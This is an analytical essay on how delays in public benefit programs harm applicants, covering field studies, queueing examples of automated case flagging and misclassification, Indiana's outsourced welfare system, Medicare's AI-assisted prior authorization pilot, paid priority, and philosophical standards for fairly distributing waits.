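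The financial damage can outlast the wait. Homonoff, Lee and Meckel (2026), in *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access*, linked participants in the San Francisco and Los Angeles studies to their credit reports and estimated the effects on people who got benefits only because of the easier interview arrangements. In Los Angeles, their credit card debt was almost $2,000 (44%) lower after three years, and the share with an overdue account was 11 percentage points lower. In San Francisco, the share with an overdue account fell by 12 points, but the change in card debt was not statistically significant. The effects grew over the three years, as one would expect if people without benefits first spend their savings, then borrow, then fall behind on payments.

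Food assistance may not account for all of this. In San Francisco, people who kept SNAP because of an earlier interview were 37 percentage points more likely to be enrolled a year later in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. A household that misses one deadline can therefore lose more than one benefit, and an agency that counts only its own program's losses would underestimate the harm.

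### Not knowing when the wait will end

Two people with the same average wait can face different costs if only one of them knows when the wait will end. Suppose both have to borrow to cover their expenses until a benefit arrives. A loan arranged in advance costs $1 for each day it covers, and each day without cover costs $5 in late fees. One person knows the wait will be 40 days and pays $40. The other has an even chance of waiting 10 days or 70. The cheapest plan for that person, on average, is to borrow for all 70 days, which costs $70.

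If the agency could say on the first day which of the two waits to expect, the second person would pay either $10 or $70, an average of $40. The waits would be just as long and vary just as much, so the $30 saving comes entirely from the information.

A published average is a poor guide to how much longer someone will wait. If nine people in ten wait 5 days and the tenth waits 105, the average is 15 days. Someone still waiting on day 6 has another 99 days to go, but would expect only 9 based on the average.

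The service rule affects how well an office can predict a wait. In the one-caseworker office, suppose a complex case arrives when there is exactly an hour of work ahead of it. Under first come first served, it will wait 60 minutes, and the office can tell the person so. If simple cases go first, the wait also depends on how many simple cases arrive later. With *V* minutes of work ahead, the wait then has

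*mean = V / (1 − ρ₁)*

*variance = V λ₁ s₁² / (1 − ρ₁)³*

where *λ₁* is the number of simple cases that arrive per minute, *s₁* is the 6 minutes each one takes and *ρ₁* is their load of 0.4. For *V* = 60, the mean is 100 minutes and the standard deviation about 26. Simple-first therefore makes this person's wait both longer and harder to predict, and the average shows only the first of these effects.

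Laboratory evidence suggests uncertainty is stressful in itself. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), Archy de Berker and colleagues had 45 volunteers play a computer game in which they sometimes received a painful electric shock. Their stress was highest when the chance of a shock was 50%, higher even than when a shock was certain. Waiting for a benefit decision is a different experience and lasts much longer.

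For *Where Is My Bus?* (2011), Kari Watkins and colleagues timed bus riders' waits in the Seattle area and asked the riders how long they thought they had waited. Riders without real-time arrival information overestimated their waits, and those with it did not. The riders chose whether to use the information, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In *Improving Service by Informing Customers About Anticipated Delays* (1999), Ward Whitt modeled a call center that tells callers how long they will wait. Callers who would have given up anyway can then leave at once instead of after a long hold. This saves them time and shortens the line, but those calling about a benefit they need still have no answer.

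The Los Angeles experiment comes closest to a field test with benefit applicants. Homonoff and colleagues report that the standard electronic message told applicants to expect a call within 10 days that "may come from a blocked/unlisted phone number." A letter gave the actual appointment, but some surveyed applicants hadn't known about it. Anyone relying on the message had to be ready to answer an unknown caller at any time during those 10 days, which is hard in a job that doesn't allow phone calls. The on-demand line removed that problem but also made the interview available sooner, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from certainty and how much from speed.

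Holt and Vinopal, quoted by Hartley, also write that waiting makes it harder to keep a predictable daily schedule, which causes stress and spoils time spent on other things. None of this work includes a number that a designer could use for the harm of uncertainty in a benefits queue. But giving people an accurate date is often much cheaper than shortening the wait.

### Waiting as a test of need

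Some economists argue that making people wait can be useful. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) uses the word "ordeal" for a burden, such as waiting, that has no value in itself but that people must bear to qualify for a benefit. An ordeal may reveal who needs help most when an agency can't observe this directly. In the paper's example, one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another only 10. An ordeal that takes away 11 units keeps the second person from applying and still leaves the first with a gain of 89. The agency could use the money it saves to pay the first person more.

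Zeckhauser (2019), in *Strategic Sorting*, calls waiting time the most common ordeal in health care. Waiting may be fairer than charging a price. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, describes the argument that inconvenience can be less regressive than cost-sharing because rich and poor people have the same 24 hours in a day.

An ordeal works only if it is substantially harder on the people it should keep out than on the people it should let in. Suppose the person who would gain 100 units is so ill that they would lose 101 by going through the process, while the other person would lose only 9. The ordeal then keeps out the wrong person. The evidence is mixed on whether ordeals more often keep out the right people or the wrong ones.

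Deshpande and Li describe two experiments in which application hurdles helped direct benefits to needier people. In Indonesia, requiring households to apply for a welfare program in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, mostly screened out those with higher incomes. In the US, help with SNAP applications brought in people who were healthier and qualified for smaller benefits than the average recipient.

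Their own study points the other way. They say that targeting improves if the people who still apply are more likely to qualify, which means that

*(1 + Δᴿ) / (1 + Δᴬ) > 1*

where *Δᴿ* is the relative change in recipients and *Δᴬ* the relative change in applications. After an office closing, the ratio was 0.84/0.90, or 0.93. The closings disproportionately deterred people who would have qualified.

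But the pattern by severity partly supports defenders of ordeals. Applications from people with the most severe disabilities fell by only 3%. The largest drop, 34%, was among people whom the agency would have turned down at first and accepted on appeal. By the government's standard of eligibility, the closings cost society about 5.4 times as much as they saved. If only the most severely disabled people ought to receive benefits, the closings saved slightly more than they cost. Whether they were worthwhile therefore depends on a judgment about who deserves help, which can't be made from the data alone.

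In San Francisco, the people who lost benefits because of a late interview were as needy as the average recipient, so the ordeal sorted people by something other than need. Homonoff and Somerville suspect that many had forgotten the appointment or never knew about it. In Los Angeles, the on-demand line most helped applicants who qualified for emergency benefits. Homonoff and colleagues also tested directly whether ordeals screen out people who would gain little, and found that removing one considerably improved the finances of the people this let in.

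These results may differ because the studies looked at different ordeals. A trip to an office mainly takes time, which is scarcer for people with well-paid work. Understanding a letter, keeping track of a deadline and reaching a busy caseworker take abilities that illness or poverty can make harder to use. Deshpande and Li show that the original theory predicts worse targeting when an ordeal is harder for less able people.

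Waits created by a throughput objective are an especially poor test of need, because they depend on how long a case takes to handle. Someone with a serious, complicated request has to wait while someone with a trivial, simple one gets through at once. In the overloaded office where a third of the people with complex cases give up, those who stay may well be the ones who want help most. But people with simple cases don't face this test, so the capacity freed when others give up doesn't go to the neediest applicants overall.

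In *Rationing with time* (2020), Rose argues that judging an ordeal requires looking beyond targeting to the burdens it places on everyone who goes through it and how those burdens are distributed. An ordeal that takes time reduces people's free time and constrains when they have it, which can deepen disadvantages they already face. After work, sleep and caring for children, one person may have six free hours a day and another only one. A three-hour errand takes half of the first person's free time for one day and all of the second person's for three days. Hartley notes that salaried employees can often make appointments during paid hours, whereas hourly workers may lose pay.

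Rose's objection applies even to an ordeal that sorts people perfectly. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, the person who needs the benefit still gives up 11 units to get it. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the agency could do instead, such as checking eligibility more closely or hiring more staff.

### From caseworkers to software

Nearly all of this evidence comes from offices where people designed the procedures and did the work. It shows that people can lose benefits and money because of delays, and that some groups lose more than others. A month without food assistance probably does the same harm whether a caseworker or an algorithm caused the delay.

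There is much less evidence on who would wait in an optimized system. The closest parallel is San Francisco's rotation, a mechanical rule for using staff efficiently, but it assigned late dates at random. A system trained to complete more cases could do so by postponing the same kinds of people every time, such as those who need an interpreter or several phone calls. It could also predict each person's wait and send them a date, which few offices have the staff to do by hand.

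Direct evidence on automation is beginning to appear. Homonoff and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bhardwaj and Tabak, who found that people's finances got worse when welfare enrollment was both automated and outsourced. Because the two changes happened together, we can't tell from this result alone how much of the harm the software caused.

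## Trace how automated sorting sends delay to particular groups

Applicants with limited English waited longer at the invented benefits office because more of their claims were complex. Software that flags doubtful cases for human review can create the same kind of gap.

Suppose software at a benefits office decides clear cases in 1 day and flags the rest for human reviewers, who decide them in 60. It flags 10% of group A's cases and 30% of group B's. The median wait is 1 day in both groups, but the means are far apart:

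*A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 60 = 6.9 days*

*B: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 60 = 18.7 days*

The 11.8-day gap between the groups is the difference in their flag rates times the extra wait for a flagged case, or 0.2 × 59. Flagged cases wait 60 days and clear cases wait 1 in both groups, so an auditor who compared only flagged cases or only clear cases would find no gap. The whole gap comes from one group being flagged more often, whether or not the flags are justified.

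More flags can also slow the review itself. Say 1,000 people apply each month, half from each group, so reviewers receive 200 flagged cases and can complete 200. If the wait is two months, Little's law implies 400 cases are pending. The office then makes the software more cautious, and flags rise by a tenth in both groups. Reviewers now receive 220 cases a month, so the backlog grows by 20 each month. After a year, 640 cases are pending, and a newly flagged case takes 96 days.

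| | Flag rate, A and B | Review time | Mean wait, A | Mean wait, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% and 30% | 60 days | 6.9 days | 18.7 days | 11.8 days |
| A year later | 11% and 33% | 96 days | 11.5 days | 32.4 days | 20.9 days |

The higher flag rates alone would have widened the gap by only 1.2 days. The other 7.9 days come from the slower review, which adds three times as much delay for group B because three times as many of its members are in that queue. Even if all 20 extra flags had fallen on group A, group B's mean wait would have risen to 29.5 days. The median wait in both groups is still 1 day.

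### Why one group gets more flags

Some systems sort by expected handling time. Interviews take longer through an interpreter, and claims take longer when the person has several employers. Even when the predictions are accurate, this sorting delays people because helping them takes more work.

Other systems sort by the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its answer. An office might automatically approve every applicant the model gives at least a 95% chance of qualifying. If most of the training records come from people with one steady job, the model will tend to give lower probabilities to people with three irregular jobs, even when they qualify.

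Sorting by completeness of documents can delay people with complicated lives, even though it seems more neutral. Everyone has to prove the same things, but these people need more documents to do it. If each document has a 5% chance of being missing or unreadable, 5% of one-document files and about 40% of ten-document files will be incomplete.

The channel people use also affects how long they wait. An online form arrives as data, while a letter has to wait for someone to scan it. People without a reliable internet connection, or whose language the website doesn't offer, are more likely to end up using the slower channel.

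An office has to know which of these routes is causing the delay, because the remedies differ. Better training data can raise the model's confidence about a group, but it won't shorten an interview held through an interpreter.

### When the sorting is wrong

*When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022) examines when sorting is worth the work it takes. In the one-caseworker office, spending 2 minutes to sort each case would add 10 minutes to the 54 minutes of work that arrive each hour, and the office could no longer keep up. Software sorts cases with almost no staff time, but it has only partial information and makes mistakes.

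Suppose that office takes simple cases first, and its software mislabels a tenth of them as complex. Cobham's formulas give a mean wait of 13.6 minutes for cases labeled simple and 136 minutes for cases labeled complex. Someone with a mislabeled case therefore waits over two hours on average for six minutes of work. Everyone else waits slightly less than under perfect sorting, because fewer cases have priority. Only the people with mislabeled cases have a reason to complain about the error, and they probably don't know about it.

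An overall error rate doesn't show whose cases the software mislabels. If a quarter of the people with simple cases belong to group B, and the software mislabels 25% of group B's simple cases but only 5% of group A's, the overall error rate for simple cases is 10%. People in group B with simple cases then wait 44 minutes on average, while those in group A wait 20.

Argon and Ziya's *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities* (2009) models a service with two types of customer, in which staff have only an imperfect signal of each customer's type, such as a triage nurse's quick judgment. If the signal is the probability that a customer is of the type that should go first, and the cost of waiting rises in proportion to time, ranking customers by that probability gives a lower average cost than sorting them into any fixed number of priority classes.

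This ranking can make people with simple cases wait longer when the software has worse information about their group. Suppose groups A and B each make up half of the applicants, and 80% of the cases in both are simple. The software identifies every case in group A correctly but can't distinguish group B's simple cases from its complex ones, so it gives each of them an 80% chance of being simple. Group B's cases therefore go behind A's simple cases and ahead of A's complex ones. In the one-caseworker office, A's simple cases wait 11 minutes on average, all of B's wait 31, and A's complex cases wait 249. Group B has the shorter average wait, 31 minutes compared with 58, but someone in group B with a simple case waits almost three times as long as someone in group A with an identical one.

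So whether poor information hurts a whole group depends on what the office does with doubtful cases. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* (1961) recommends a third, "mixed" class for customers the office can't classify with certainty. A slow review queue like the one in the flagging example is much harsher, because it makes every doubtful case wait longer than every clear one.

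### Retraining on the cases that finished

Delay can also affect what the software learns next. Suppose the office retrains its model each quarter on the cases it both received and decided in the last 90 days. That set includes nearly all the clear cases. A flagged case that takes 60 days to decide is included only if it arrived in the first 30, so about two-thirds of the flagged cases are missing. Flagged cases make up 30% of group B's submissions but only 13% of its training records. Once reviews take 96 days, the set includes no flagged cases, and the model gets no new examples of the cases in which it had low confidence.

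People who give up can distort the records further. If the office enters their cases as denials, the model may learn to classify similar cases as ineligible.

Human review could instead help group B. A reviewer's decision adds new evidence, while the software's decision only repeats what the model already predicts. To use that evidence, the office can wait until all of a month's cases are finished before training on them. It can also have reviewers decide a random sample of flagged cases right away.

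### Indiana's automated welfare offices

Until 2007, families on welfare in Indiana had local caseworkers who met them in person and guided them through the process. The state then hired IBM, under a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion, to handle applications and renewals online and by phone. It wanted to reduce fraud, lower costs and make access easier, and it kept the final decision on who qualified. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centers, that tasks went into a computerized queue, and that applicants spoke to a different person each time they called.

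The new call centers soon left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. The number of unprocessed documents rose from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. A single missing document was enough for a denial, and denial notices didn't identify the mistake. Employees who had fallen behind sometimes recommended premature denials to make their work look more timely. Denied applicants had to reapply or appeal, which could take months.

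The state later sued IBM, and its complaint describes a deaf woman who couldn't do the required telephone interview and got her benefits only after a considerable delay. Another woman missed an interview because she was in the hospital with terminal cancer, and she lost her benefits even though she called to explain. These cases show that some people couldn't comply with a rule that was the same for everyone, but the state chose them to win a lawsuit, so they can't establish how common such cases were.

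IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. The state halted the rollout in January 2009, with 59 of its 92 counties converted, and ended the contract that December. Wu and Meyer used the partial rollout as a natural experiment, comparing enrollment in the converted counties with enrollment in the others through records of nearly 3 million recipients. They excluded the two most populous counties.

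The comparison is valid if both sets of counties would have followed the same trend without the conversion. The converted counties were poorer and more rural, but food assistance enrollment in the two sets had moved in parallel for 18 years. Unemployment also followed similar paths during the recession that began around the same time. Adding border counties in neighboring states to the comparison barely changed the results.

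The table covers SNAP, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children.

| | TANF | SNAP | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time between eligibility checks | 6 months | 6–12 months | 12 months |
| Enrollment one year after conversion | −24% | −15% | −4% |
| Monthly exit rate, in percentage points | +1.05 | +0.74 | +0.04 (not significant) |
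| Enrollment among people who had been in all three programs | −11.5% | −4.2% | −0.02% (not significant) |
| Enrollment six years after conversion | No difference | −3% (not significant) | −2% |

The row for people who had been in all three programs compares the programs for the same people. They were much more likely to lose TANF, which checked them most often, than Medicaid. Each check was another chance for a document to go missing or a call to go unanswered.

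Recipients who lost their existing benefits in the converted counties were needier than those who lost them elsewhere. People who left SNAP in the converted counties had 7.9% lower incomes over the previous three years, after adjustment for earlier differences. They also had a 5.1% higher rate of disability and were 3.5% more likely to be non-white. Counties with high poverty rates lost a larger share of their enrollment.

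The pattern was the opposite among new applicants. The people who still got onto SNAP had incomes 8.9% lower than before, so the obstacles mostly kept out those who were better off. Wu and Meyer suggest that burdens drive away both the least needy, who turn up mainly as first-time applicants, and the most needy, who stay on a program long enough to face repeated checks. SNAP overpayments also fell sharply in Indiana relative to the whole country, so some of the people the system kept out were probably ineligible.

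Wu and Meyer measured enrollment, which doesn't show how long anyone waited. Indiana also automated, centralized and outsourced the work at once, and its problems came from call centers and document handling rather than a predictive model. But a better model wouldn't have helped the deaf applicant if the office still required a telephone interview.

### AI-assisted prior authorization in Medicare

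Prior authorization is approval that a doctor must get from an insurer before treatment to be sure the insurer will pay. Traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, seldom required it. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) introduced it for 13 services in six states, under a pilot called WISeR. The services include steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. Private companies use AI to help review the requests.

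According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a licensed clinician must review every refusal. This protects patients from refusal by software alone, but any request the software doesn't approve has to wait for a person. In Texas, about 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. About a quarter of the requests eventually approved therefore needed the extra step.

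The companies are supposed to respond within 72 hours. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records and reports that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that in February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Genzeon replied that it had resolved most of the causes. The Arizona contractor said its work met the deadlines by the end of that month. These delays date from a rushed launch, so waits may have improved since.

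Hospitals in Washington State were still reporting long waits in April. Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposes the program, reports in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* that the University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15–20 days for a response. In a survey of 16 hospitals, procedures that had taken about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. The report describes the survey figure both as the time to approval and as the time to complete the procedure.

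The 72-hour target has the same timing problem as the Social Security figures. According to Healthcare Dive's *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (2026), the reported turnaround seems to end with the company's decision, although the doctor still has to receive a tracking number. One provider told CMS about waiting more than a month and a half for that number. In a letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), the lawmakers ask for the average, median and percentile times for each step in each state.

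CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their refusals avert. It pays only once per patient and service, pays nothing if a resubmission or appeal succeeds, and reduces payments for slow or inaccurate work. EFF found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. Because a refusal earns money only if it stands, a company gains when a doctor doesn't resubmit. This doesn't prove that any company has made resubmission difficult on purpose, and companies bear the cost of processing every resubmission. But like a throughput target, the payment formula can reward a company when people give up.

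CMS has not published WISeR waits by patients' race, income, language or disability, and the hospital survey doesn't break waits down that way either, so nobody outside the program can tell whether some groups wait longer. EFF says it is unclear whether the program has any safeguards against algorithmic bias. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that insurers in three other markets denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025, with large differences between insurers. Those denial rates don't show how long patients waited or which patients waited longest. CMS could calculate waits for several groups without asking patients for more information, because Medicare's enrollment records already include age, race, disability and whether someone also has Medicaid.

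The figures should also separate patients by their provider's approval record. Since June 2026, providers with an average approval rate of 80% or more have received a one-year exemption from WISeR review, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*. The exemption reduces reviewers' work and rewards careful requests. But if small clinics miss the 80% mark because they have fewer people to prepare the paperwork, all their patients keep waiting for review, even those whose own requests have no errors.

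### Paying to go first

Some services openly sell places in the queue. US Citizenship and Immigration Services offers premium processing for many employers' petitions on behalf of foreign workers. For a fee of almost $3,000, it promises to act on most of them within 15 business days or refund the money. A request for more evidence counts as acting, and a new period starts when the agency receives the reply.

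AI companies sell speed too. In 2025 OpenAI introduced a priority tier with faster responses at a higher price per token and a cheaper tier with slower responses. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered half-price processing for batches of requests that can wait up to 24 hours.

These prices can show how much an hour of waiting costs each customer. The *cμ* rule requires that figure, and an office rarely knows it. A company with a report due tonight pays for speed, while one indexing old documents takes the discount.

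Fees can also pay for capacity, and a little extra capacity can make up for a lot of queue-jumping. In the one-caseworker office, the average wait is 87 minutes under first come first served. If a fifth of the people pay to go first, and their cases are the same mix as everyone else's, they wait an average of 10.6 minutes and the others wait 106. But if the fees make the office 2% faster, the others wait 86 minutes, slightly less than under first come first served. A 2% speedup makes this much difference because the office is near full load.

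That benefit depends on spending the money to shorten the queue. In 2017 the immigration agency suspended premium processing for H-1B skilled-worker visas because a surge in premium requests had kept it from processing long-pending petitions. A 2020 law expanded premium processing and allowed the agency to spend the fees on reducing its backlogs. Because few people pay to skip a short line, any seller of priority also has a reason to keep the ordinary line slow.

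Even when the money buys capacity, willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as urgency. A large firm may spend $3,000 to avoid a minor inconvenience, while someone who will lose their apartment if a benefit comes a month late may be unable to pay $50. Where AI companies charge by the token, people whose languages take more tokens also pay more to prioritize the same message.

This matters more when people can't switch providers. A customer who dislikes an AI company's prices can often use a competitor, but someone waiting for a government decision can't. A public office that sells priority could set a maximum wait for people who don't pay, and suspend sales whenever their waits exceed it.

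## Choose what the distribution of waits should satisfy

A maximum wait is one of several standards an office could set for distributing waits. Philosophers and queueing researchers have defended others, and the choice of standard can determine who goes first.

Suppose four people are waiting for the only caseworker at a benefits office. Nobody else applies, and the caseworker finishes each case before starting the next.

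| Applicant | Days waited so far | Days of work needed | Harm per day of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Dan | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The harm scores are rough judgments. Ada and Ben can live on savings for now, Cara is behind on her rent, and Dan is borrowing at high interest. Let *Wᵢ* be person *i*'s total wait until the caseworker starts on their case, including the days already waited, and let *cᵢ* be their harm per day. The harm to person *i* is *hᵢ = cᵢWᵢ*. The next table shows the order each standard leads to and the harm to each person. Where a standard allows several orders, the table shows the one with the least total harm, except in the lottery row, which shows both possible results.

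| Standard | Order | Ada | Ben | Cara | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total harm | Dan, Ben, Cara, Ada | 38 | 12 | 28 | 0 | 78 |
| First come, first served | Ada, Ben, Cara, Dan | 30 | 16 | 44 | 36 | 126 |
| Equal waits for like cases | Ada, Dan, Cara, Ben | 30 | 23 | 48 | 18 | 119 |
| Priority to the worse off | Cara, Dan, Ben, Ada | 38 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 86 |
| Best outcome for the worst off | Cara, Ada, Dan, Ben | 35 | 23 | 16 | 33 | 107 |
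| No wait over 35 days | Dan, Ben, Ada, Cara | 33 | 12 | 52 | 0 | 97 |
| Most urgent first, ties by lot | Cara, Dan, then Ada or Ben | 37 or 38 | 23 or 17 | 16 | 15 | 91 or 86 |

Ada, Cara and Dan each come first under some standard, and each of the four comes last under at least one. A shortest-first rule would take Ben, Dan, Cara and Ada in that order, for a total of 79.

### Least total harm

The aim here is to minimize *Σ cᵢWᵢ*. Its defenders hold that a given amount of hardship is equally bad whoever suffers it, so the office should cause as little total hardship as it can. The *cμ* rule does this by ranking people on harm per day divided by the days of work their case needs, which gives Dan 1.5, Ben 1, Cara 0.8 and Ada 0.17.

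Total harm is sometimes lowest when the office never serves someone. Suppose a new case like Ben's arrives every day, which is enough to keep the caseworker busy. If the caseworker spent six days on Ada's case, six of these people would be in line from then on, causing 6 units of harm a day, while leaving Ada in line causes only 1. By the same reasoning, the office would leave out a whole group of people with long cases and low scores, however long they had waited.

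The sum also treats every day of a wait as equally harmful, which isn't true of delays near a deadline, such as San Francisco's late interviews. Larson (1987), in *Perspectives on Queues*, notes that the average wait matters less when harm doesn't rise in proportion to the delay. If the sum counted each day as more harmful than the one before, Ada's priority would rise as she waited and she would eventually reach the front. But someone would have to find out how fast the harm grows and for whom.

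### First come, first served

Many people see serving in order of arrival as a form of respect, because everyone joins the same line and no one can use rank or money to get ahead. John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, cite Stuart Corbridge's account of government offices in rural eastern India, where poor women waited for hours or days while local political bosses walked in and demanded to see the highest official.

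People also get angry when others overtake them. Larson calls being overtaken a "slip" and overtaking someone a "skip". He told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that customers tend to remember the slips but not the skips. An office that reorders its line should therefore expect more complaints than thanks, even if most people are better off.

John and Millum argue that waiting longer doesn't in itself give anyone a stronger claim. Shoppers resent someone with two items who pushes in front of them, but they accept an express lane, which also lets people with few items finish first. They object to someone breaking the rules. In another example, a government says it will decide by the end of the week how to distribute a scarce flu drug, and frightened people start lining up outside. John and Millum doubt that lining up obliges the government to serve them first.

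Once a reasonably just queue exists, though, people in it have a duty to follow its rules, since each of them benefits when the others do. An office that announces a rule also makes a commitment. If Ada applied when the office promised to serve people in order of application date, it has a strong reason to keep that promise and apply any new rule only to later applicants.

The main practical objection is that the rule rewards people who can apply early. John and Millum quote the philosopher Norman Daniels, who says it favors patients who are "better off and better educated". They reply that an office can often correct for this, for example by helping people who have trouble applying or by replacing a physical line with a virtual one. It can also choose when to start counting a person's wait. If Dan spent 40 days trying to get through on the phone, counting from his first call would put him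 ahead of Ada. Because John and Millum think waiting time has no moral weight of its own, they see no single correct starting point and recommend the one that best balances efficiency, equality and fairness.

Whether the office has to correct for late applications depends on why it cares about equal treatment. Derek Parfit's lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1995) discusses a similar problem, in which people are about to divide some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters the goods unevenly among them. Someone who wanted equal shares only to avoid favoritism has no reason to redistribute the goods, because nobody showed favoritism, but someone who thinks the inequality is bad in itself does. Similarly, an office that uses arrival order only to prevent favoritism could leave Dan's late start uncorrected, but an office that cares how long people go without money has a reason to correct for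 it.

*Quantifying Fairness in Queuing Systems* (Avi-Itzhak, Levy and Raz, 2008) makes a related distinction between fairness of the queue and fairness at large. An office can serve people in the exact order they joined and still be unfair at large if some of them had no way of joining sooner.

### Equal waits, and equality by slowing everyone down

Equal treatment of like cases means that *Wᵢ = Wⱼ* whenever *i* and *j* are alike in the relevant ways. The philosopher John Broome gives a general reason for this. In his theory, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal satisfaction (summarized in Sharadin 2016, *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*).

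A promise to treat like cases alike means little until the office specifies what makes cases alike. If only urgency counts, Ada and Ben have equal claims. Ada has already waited 30 days, so the office gets closest to equal waits by serving her first and Ben last, after 23 days. If handling time also counts, no two of the four cases are alike, and the standard doesn't constrain the order.

The office could make the two waits equal by leaving Ben's file closed for another week after the other three cases are done. Ben would then wait 30 days, the same as Ada, but the caseworker would sit idle and nobody would benefit. Parfit calls this the leveling down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then making the better-off worse off must be an improvement in one respect, even when nobody gains, and many people find that absurd.

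In John and Millum's medical version, two more patients need a kidney each day and one kidney becomes available. The first six patients, served in order of arrival, wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients trade places, the waits are 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3. The mean is still 1.5 days, but the squared differences from it add up to 9.5 instead of 5.5. The hospital could also make the waits equal by holding kidneys back until everyone has waited three days, but then five patients would wait longer than they would in order of arrival, and none would wait less. John and Millum therefore look for the most equal distribution among those that can't be improved for one person without hurting another. First come, first served provides it when each day of waiting is equally bad for every patient.

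Some egalitarians agree that their view implies what the levelling down objection claims. Parfit quotes Larry Temkin, who believes that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. Temkin doesn't want to blind anybody, because he thinks equality isn't all that matters. He argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection can be resisted. Parfit (2012) argues that giving acceptable verdicts overall isn't enough to defend such a view, because a moral theory must also be right about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

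Broome's position is similar to Temkin's in practice. In passages that Piller quotes in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome holds that candidates with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Saunders objects in *Fairness between competing claims* (2010) that fairness can't depend only on how people's shares compare. But Broome also thinks that fairness can be outweighed. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that you should save the five anyway.

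This dispute matters to an office mainly when the office picks a number to track. A target for the *gap* between two classes can reward slowing the faster one, while a limit on the slower class's wait doesn't.

The variance of waiting times has the same weakness, though it is a common measure of fairness in queues. Avi-Itzhak and Levy (2004), in *On measuring fairness in queues*, derived a fairness measure from a few basic principles, starting with the case where all jobs take equally long, and found that variance can measure fairness under a wide class of service rules. Avi-Itzhak, Levy and Raz later pointed out, in *Locality of reference and the use of Sojourn time variance*, that variance has the disadvantage of comparing people who were never in line together. If everyone waits 10 minutes on Monday and 60 on Tuesday, the variance is high even though nobody was treated differently from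 the others in line that day. Customers may still mind the longer wait. Zhou and Soman (2008), in *Consumers' waiting in queues*, note that someone who arrives just after a large group waits longer than average even if nobody overtakes them, and argue that people care about more than the order of service.

Other measures take handling time into account. Sandmann, in *Analysis of a Queueing Fairness Measure*, starts from two principles. If two jobs are equally long, the one that arrived first should finish first, and if two arrive together, the shorter one should finish first. Neither principle applies to Ada and Ben, because she applied earlier and his case is shorter. Sandmann's measure adds up how often a later arrival overtakes someone and how often someone has to wait for a case at least as long as their own. For the four applicants, first come, first served and shortest first both score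 4, so the measure gives the office no reason to choose one over the other. The score under first come, first served comes entirely from waiting behind long cases, and the score under shortest first comes entirely from overtaking.

### Priority to the worse off

Parfit's alternative to equality is the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares them to people high on a mountain, who have trouble breathing but would have just as much trouble if nobody lived below them. Likewise, helping people who are badly off matters more because of how badly off they are, whether or not others are doing better. Someone who holds this view sees nothing good in making Ben wait longer for the sake of equality.

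One way to express this for waits is to minimize

*Σ hᵢᵖ*

with *p* greater than 1, so that each further unit of harm counts for more when a person has already suffered a lot. The table uses *p* = 2. Compared with the least-harm order, Cara's harm falls from 28 to 16, while Dan's rises from 0 to 15 and Ben's from 12 to 17. Total harm goes up by 8, which is the cost of helping the person under more pressure.

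The exponent determines how strong the priority is. With *p* = 4, Ada moves ahead of Ben. From *p* = 9 upward, the order is the same as under the standard of the best outcome for the worst off, which minimizes the largest *hᵢ*. Parfit acknowledges that the Priority View doesn't specify how much extra weight to give, and that we have to use our judgment. A designer who sets *p* = 2 because squares are convenient is still deciding how much extra weight to give, without realizing it.

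The worst-off standard needs no exponent, but it can add far more harm to others than it spares the worst-off person. Here it lowers Ada's harm from 38 to 35 by raising Dan's from 15 to 33 and Ben's from 17 to 23. The philosopher John Rawls made a principle of this kind famous, but he applied it to a society's basic institutions, where the worst off may be badly off for life. It is harder to defend in a line where the worst-off person is only slightly worse off than the second worst off.

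### A guaranteed maximum

Harry Frankfurt rejects the concern with comparison altogether. In *On Inequality* (2015), Frankfurt argues that what matters morally about money is that each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would be of no special concern that some had more. The matching standard for waits is a limit *L* with

*Wᵢ ≤ L for every person i*

A limit like this is easy to explain, and each applicant can tell whether the office has met it. It also protects people whose needs the office knows nothing about.

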